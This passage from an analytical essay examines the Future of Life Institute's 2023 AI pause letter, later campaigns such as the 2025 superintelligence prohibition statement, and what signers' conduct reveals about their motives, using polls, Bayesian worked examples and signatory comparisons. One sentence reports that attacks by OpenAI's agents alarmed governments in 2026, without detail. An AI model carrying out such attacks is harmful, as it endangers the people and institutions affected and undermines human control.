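Six months after the letter, FLI was fairly pleased with its effect on opinion but unhappy with the companies. It now wanted developers to prove that a powerful system was safe to get a licence before deploying it. Anthony Aguirre complained that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". Russell was more positive. He had once compared humanity's response to AI to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens, and he said that after the pause letter humanity had come back to the office and read the email.

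A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that AI companies had, if anything, sped up, while spending heavily on computing and lobbying against regulation. He welcomed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, a joint declaration by 28 countries at the British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI law. But he thought the technology had moved faster than the rules.

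He did not claim that the letter had caused any of these measures, and he was right not to. The European Commission had proposed its law in 2021, and FLI was already lobbying for it to cover general-purpose models before the letter. That lobbying succeeded, and it is probably a better example of FLI's influence on law than the pause letter. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### From a pause to a prohibition

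Signers of FLI's next big statement, in October 2025, called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. They wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such a system safely and keep control of it, and strong public support for building it. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), misstated the target. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a less capable system than superintelligence, and the signers had not asked for a prohibition on it.

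The new request was stricter than the pause letter because it had no end date, so a company could not wait for it to expire. But it was looser in that it applied only to systems that nobody had yet built. A lab could train a model many times larger than GPT-4 and deny that it was developing superintelligence, and the statement contained no test for settling the dispute. It also did not name anyone to judge whether scientists agreed or the public approved. Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures more than a ban in the usual sense, which suggests that signers again understood the same text differently.

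Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari all signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, who had rejected the pause in 2023, joined them. Current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, two in all according to SiliconANGLE. The Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures by 2026, more than four times as many as on the pause letter.

#### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 FLI brought campaigners together in New Orleans to work on a broader text, which it published in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Trade unions, religious groups and political organisations from left and right support it. The groups led by Harris and Rotenberg endorsed it, as did ControlAI, which Connor Leahy joined that month. i-SCOOP lists Bengio, Russell and Harris among the individual supporters.

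They repeated the call for a ban on superintelligence and also demanded safety tests for consumer products and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause catastrophes. In Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, Tegmark described the industry's course as a "race to replace" people.

FLI had changed its method along with its demands. In 2023 it gathered experts to ask the labs to stop, but in 2026 it was building a mass movement to pressure politicians. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page run by an international campaign group, invites people to help create the largest public campaign on AI in history. It names Elon Musk, the pause letter's most famous signer, as one of the billionaires racing to "conquer AI". More than a million people had signed the declaration by September.

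A million signatures show that the campaign can reach people, but signing takes only a moment and an email address. The Future of Life Institute's opinion research also needs some caution. In its *New Poll* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely US voters supported human oversight of AI, but the pollsters asked them to choose between opposing statements, and such results depend a good deal on how the rejected option is worded.

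The campaign's traceable results are modest and fall short of a prohibition. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on a form for reporting harm from AI and on training for crisis counsellors. In September several world leaders at the United Nations called for control of the most powerful AI, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents alarmed many governments.

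### Did the letter open the debate?

FLI's claim that the letter started the worldwide conversation about AI risk is hard to accept given the order of events. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and Fortune (2023) dates the surge in headlines and investment to that release. Hurst (2023) says the letter arrived during a burst of public interest in ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney.

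Many people were already worried about AI before the letter. In a Monmouth University poll from January 2023, 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. This fits Tegmark's view that people had been anxious in private and needed permission to say so, rather than the idea that FLI made them worried.

The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August. But the release of GPT-4, the letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction risk all came between those two surveys, and people were using chatbots themselves throughout, so nobody can say how much any one of these contributed to the rise.

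Hinton's departure from Google is a rival explanation that is particularly awkward for FLI. He announced it on 1 May, about five weeks after the letter came out, and newspapers around the world reported that a founder of modern AI had left the company to warn about the technology. He had not signed the letter and disagreed with its main request. Bengio, who also famously changed his mind in 2023, attributed this to ChatGPT and the speed of progress. Both men would very likely have spoken out that year even without the letter.

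The letter more plausibly made a pause a subject of ordinary politics. Before it, hardly anyone outside a small circle of researchers discussed halting the largest training runs. Within weeks, pollsters were asking the public about a six-month pause, and in May senators debated one with Altman and Marcus. ChatGPT probably prompted the hearing, but the letter helped shape the discussion there. Axios reached a similar conclusion in September 2023.

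The clearest direct response came on 17 April 2023, when twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI law published an open letter. They found parts of FLI's letter too alarmist but agreed with its core message, and they asked for a global summit on very powerful AI. Britain held such a summit that November. The twelve did not organise it, and the British government had its own reasons for wanting one, so the pause letter was at most one influence among several.

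Some critics thought the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had drawn attention to the wrong dangers. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, objected that its priorities suited FLI's supporters and neglected people AI was already harming. FLI has since moved some way towards her concerns. The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (FLI, 2026) covers jobs, privacy and childhood, and the superintelligence ban is now one demand among many.

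## How much the record can reveal about motives

Almost all the public information about what signers did next covers roughly thirty people, or one in every thousand signers. Most of them were famous before they signed or did something afterwards that made the news. An engineer who turned down a job at OpenAI because of the letter would have left hardly any public trace.

Press coverage can distort the picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 30,000 signers later did something that looked at odds with the letter. Journalists wrote about ten of them, and about ten other signers who became campaigners. Someone who relied on that coverage would conclude that half of all signers had acted in ways that looked at odds with the letter, when the real figure was 1%.

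Struckman and Kupiec complained in 2023 that almost nobody paid attention to most of the signers. Their survey is still the closest thing to a systematic study, but they finished it about two months after the letter's date, too early to examine much of what the signers did afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a follow-up since.

Searching "Pacing the Frontier" for the same names misses anyone who had already left the AI companies, and people leave them all the time. Jacob Coxon signed that statement in July as an Anthropic employee and had resigned by mid-September, according to Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*

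### A worked example with invented numbers

Even a complete record of what somebody did may not reveal why they signed. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which their conduct should change the odds that one explanation is right rather than another. You multiply the initial odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the conduct is under the first explanation divided by how probable it is under the second.

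Two motives could explain why someone with enough money to start an AI lab signed the letter. A strategic signer wanted to slow rivals, while a conditional signer sincerely wanted everyone to pause but felt free to compete if they didn't. All the percentages below are invented, and the second and third rows apply to signers who founded a lab.

| Conduct | Chance if strategic | Chance if conditional | Likelihood ratio |
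|---|---|---|---|
| Founds a lab when no pause follows | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| Was preparing the lab before signing and did not disclose it | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Refuses a credible offer of a joint pause | 80% | 10% | 8 |

Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1. Learning that the signer founded a lab raises the odds that the signer was strategic to 1.125 to 1, so the probability goes from 50% to 53%. The observer has learned almost nothing, because both kinds of signer would probably have founded the lab. Chances of 9% and 8% would have given the same answer, because only the ratio matters.

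Undisclosed preparation doubles the odds that a signer was strategic, to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. A strategic signer accepts a credible offer 20% of the time and a conditional signer 90%. Refusing one would therefore multiply the odds by eight, to 18 to 1, or 95%, while accepting would reduce them to 1 to 2, or 33%.

The starting point matters too. An observer who began at 20% would reach only 36% after the undisclosed preparation, and 82% after a refusal.

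The first two rows apply to Musk because he was already preparing xAI when he signed and did not disclose it. Disagreements about him may mostly be about the second row. If someone thinks a conditional signer would have kept quiet for commercial reasons 55% of the time, rather than 30%, their final probability is 55% instead of 69%.

Nobody made Musk the kind of offer described in the third row. His reported lobbying against an AI regulator in 2026 is a poor substitute for that evidence, because a sincere signer might also object to a body that his competitors would dominate. If that lobbying were twice as likely from a strategic signer as from a conditional one, it would raise the probability that he signed strategically from 69% to 82%. His support for SB 1047 would then lower it.

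OpenAI's counterclaims and its lawyer's questions to Musk at the trial both rely on the timing of xAI's founding, so an observer should count that timing as evidence only once.

Founding a lab is much better evidence against a third explanation, that the signer thought nobody should build such systems at all. If the three explanations start out equally likely, and a signer who believed this would found a lab only 2% of the time, then the founding lowers the probability of that explanation from 33% to about 1%. The strategic and conditional explanations remain close together, at 52% and 47%.

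### People who did not sign

If signing the pause letter revealed something about a person, signers should have behaved differently afterwards from similar people who did not sign. The best-known non-signers took a public position of their own two months after the letter.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who had signed the pause letter, had suggested using one sentence so that more people could agree on it. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to create common knowledge that many experts took the danger seriously.

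Geoffrey Hinton signed the one-sentence statement, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The three company heads kept building larger models afterwards, but the statement contained no request to stop. Musk is not on the published list, although two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are.

| Person | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ran a frontier lab in 2025 |
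|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Signed | Signed | No |
| Elon Musk | Signed | No | No | Yes |
| Sam Altman | No | Signed | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | No | Signed | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | No | Signed | No | Yes |

Among these six people, the ones who stayed off the 2025 statement are exactly the ones who run labs, and knowing who signed the pause letter doesn't help predict who signed the statement. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed Musk, Altman and Amodei among the notable absences. Hinton has since behaved much more like Bengio than like the executives. In October 2026 he and Bengio joined 400 scientists in asking for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

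Six famous people are far too few to establish a rule, and their jobs are related to their beliefs. Hinton could speak freely because he had left Google, and he left because he was worried. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence is also unlikely to run a company trying to build it. So even when a person's job predicts their conduct better than their signature does, their beliefs may have influenced their choice of job.

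Lab heads don't all behave alike either. In September 2026 Altman supported slower development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Neither had signed the pause letter, so signing it can't explain the difference.

Safety researchers at Google DeepMind make a fairer comparison, because they do similar work for the same employer. Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar were among the letter's first signers, but their colleagues Rohin Shah and Mary Phuong were not. All five signed the extinction statement. Krakovna, Kenton, Shah and Phuong were still at Google in July 2026 and signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to the list copied by akrolsmir. Nobody could tell from those four researchers' later jobs and signatures which of them had signed the pause letter.

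Signing the 2023 letter is still some evidence about motives, since Krakovna and Kenton took a risk with their employer that Shah and Phuong did not. But there is no visible difference between the two pairs in what they did next.

### How many signed again

According to the public lists, at least 65 of the first 199 people to appear as signers of the pause letter, or about a third, also signed the extinction statement. The pause letter names come from *List of Signatories in the Letter*, an unofficial copy from March 2023. Its first 100 entries contain 99 people, because Craig Peters of Getty Images appears twice, and at least 35 of them signed the extinction statement. At least 30 of the next 100, who include far fewer household names, also signed it.

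The method was to match names, allowing for small differences, and then check that the jobs or institutions were compatible. For example, "Joshua David Greene" on one list was matched with "Joshua Greene" on the other because both were at Harvard. Both counts are minimums, since the extinction statement's web page shows only some of its names until a reader asks for more. False matches are unlikely because most of these people are professors with a named university. The extinction statement's signatures are fairly reliable because the organisers confirmed them by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

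Counts for the later statements are much rougher.

| Later statement | Signers among the 99 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | At least 35 | Comparison of the two lists |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | At least 4 | News reports and FLI: Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Harari |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 2, probably 3 | List of AI company employees: Krakovna, Kenton, probably Alyssa Vance |

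The last two numbers are not signs of fading commitment. A full comparison with the 2025 list would almost certainly find more than four. Hardly any of the 99 could have signed the 2026 statement, which was for employees of frontier AI companies.

An overlap of about a third (35 of 99) is high compared with professors in general, very few of whom signed either document. But people who had just signed one public warning about AI were obvious people to ask to sign another. Some of the 35 may have signed because they were emailed a request, and some of the other 64 may never have received one.

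A missing name also doesn't show that somebody lost interest. Gary Marcus and Marc Rotenberg are not among the 35, but both kept campaigning for years. Emad Mostaque, who is among the 35, kept building AI.

A second signature is not even firm evidence that the signer believed the statement. Moshe Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec in April 2023 that doomsday was not upon us, but he also signed the extinction statement. He may have changed his mind within weeks, or he may have thought the risk unlikely but still worth reducing. Someone who read only the two lists of signers would probably have counted him among the most frightened people on them.

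### A study that could be done

A better test would start with people chosen before anyone knew how they would behave. The first 99 names would work, since FLI said it had checked the names near the top. Because those are mostly prominent people, researchers should add a random sample from further down the list, after confirming each signature.

They would then record each person's job in March 2023 and once a year after that, along with public acts such as:

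- founding, joining, financing or leaving an AI company
- supporting or opposing a particular law
- testifying or campaigning
- signing later statements

They would need the same information for the years before 2023. Otherwise they would credit the letter with campaigns that people such as Rotenberg and Tristan Harris were already running. Someone should also remove every mention of the pause letter from the biographies before two other people code them separately, so that knowing who signed can't influence judgements such as whether a job counts as safety work.

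Choosing non-signers for comparison is harder. Matching each signer with someone of the same field, seniority, country and type of employer would account for the most obvious differences. But signers were probably already more worried about AI, so researchers should also match on what people had said about it before March 2023. Earlier open letters would help establish that.

The best comparison group would be people who refused FLI's request to sign. Presumably there were some, but probably only FLI knows who they were, and it may have promised them confidentiality.

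A study of this size could reliably detect only large differences. With 100 signers and 100 matched non-signers, and an outcome that applies to about a third of them, chance alone could produce a gap of 13 percentage points. The true gap would have to be about 19 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The problem is worse for rare outcomes. If 5% of non-signers joined a frontier lab, about 17% of signers would have to do so for the same chance of detection. Recruiting four non-signers for every signer would reduce the 19 points to about 15.

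If signers and matched non-signers joined labs and opposed regulation equally often, knowing that someone signed would add little to predictions of their conduct based on their job and earlier opinions. If signers opposed fewer binding rules than matched non-signers did, that would be evidence against the strategic reading as a general account of signers, though a few could still have signed for strategic reasons. The strategic reading would have more support if signers with a stake in a trailing AI company backed limits on the leaders in 2023, then opposed similar limits once their own company had caught up. There may be too few such people for statistics, so researchers would have to examine them one at a time and look for messages they wrote before the letter came out.
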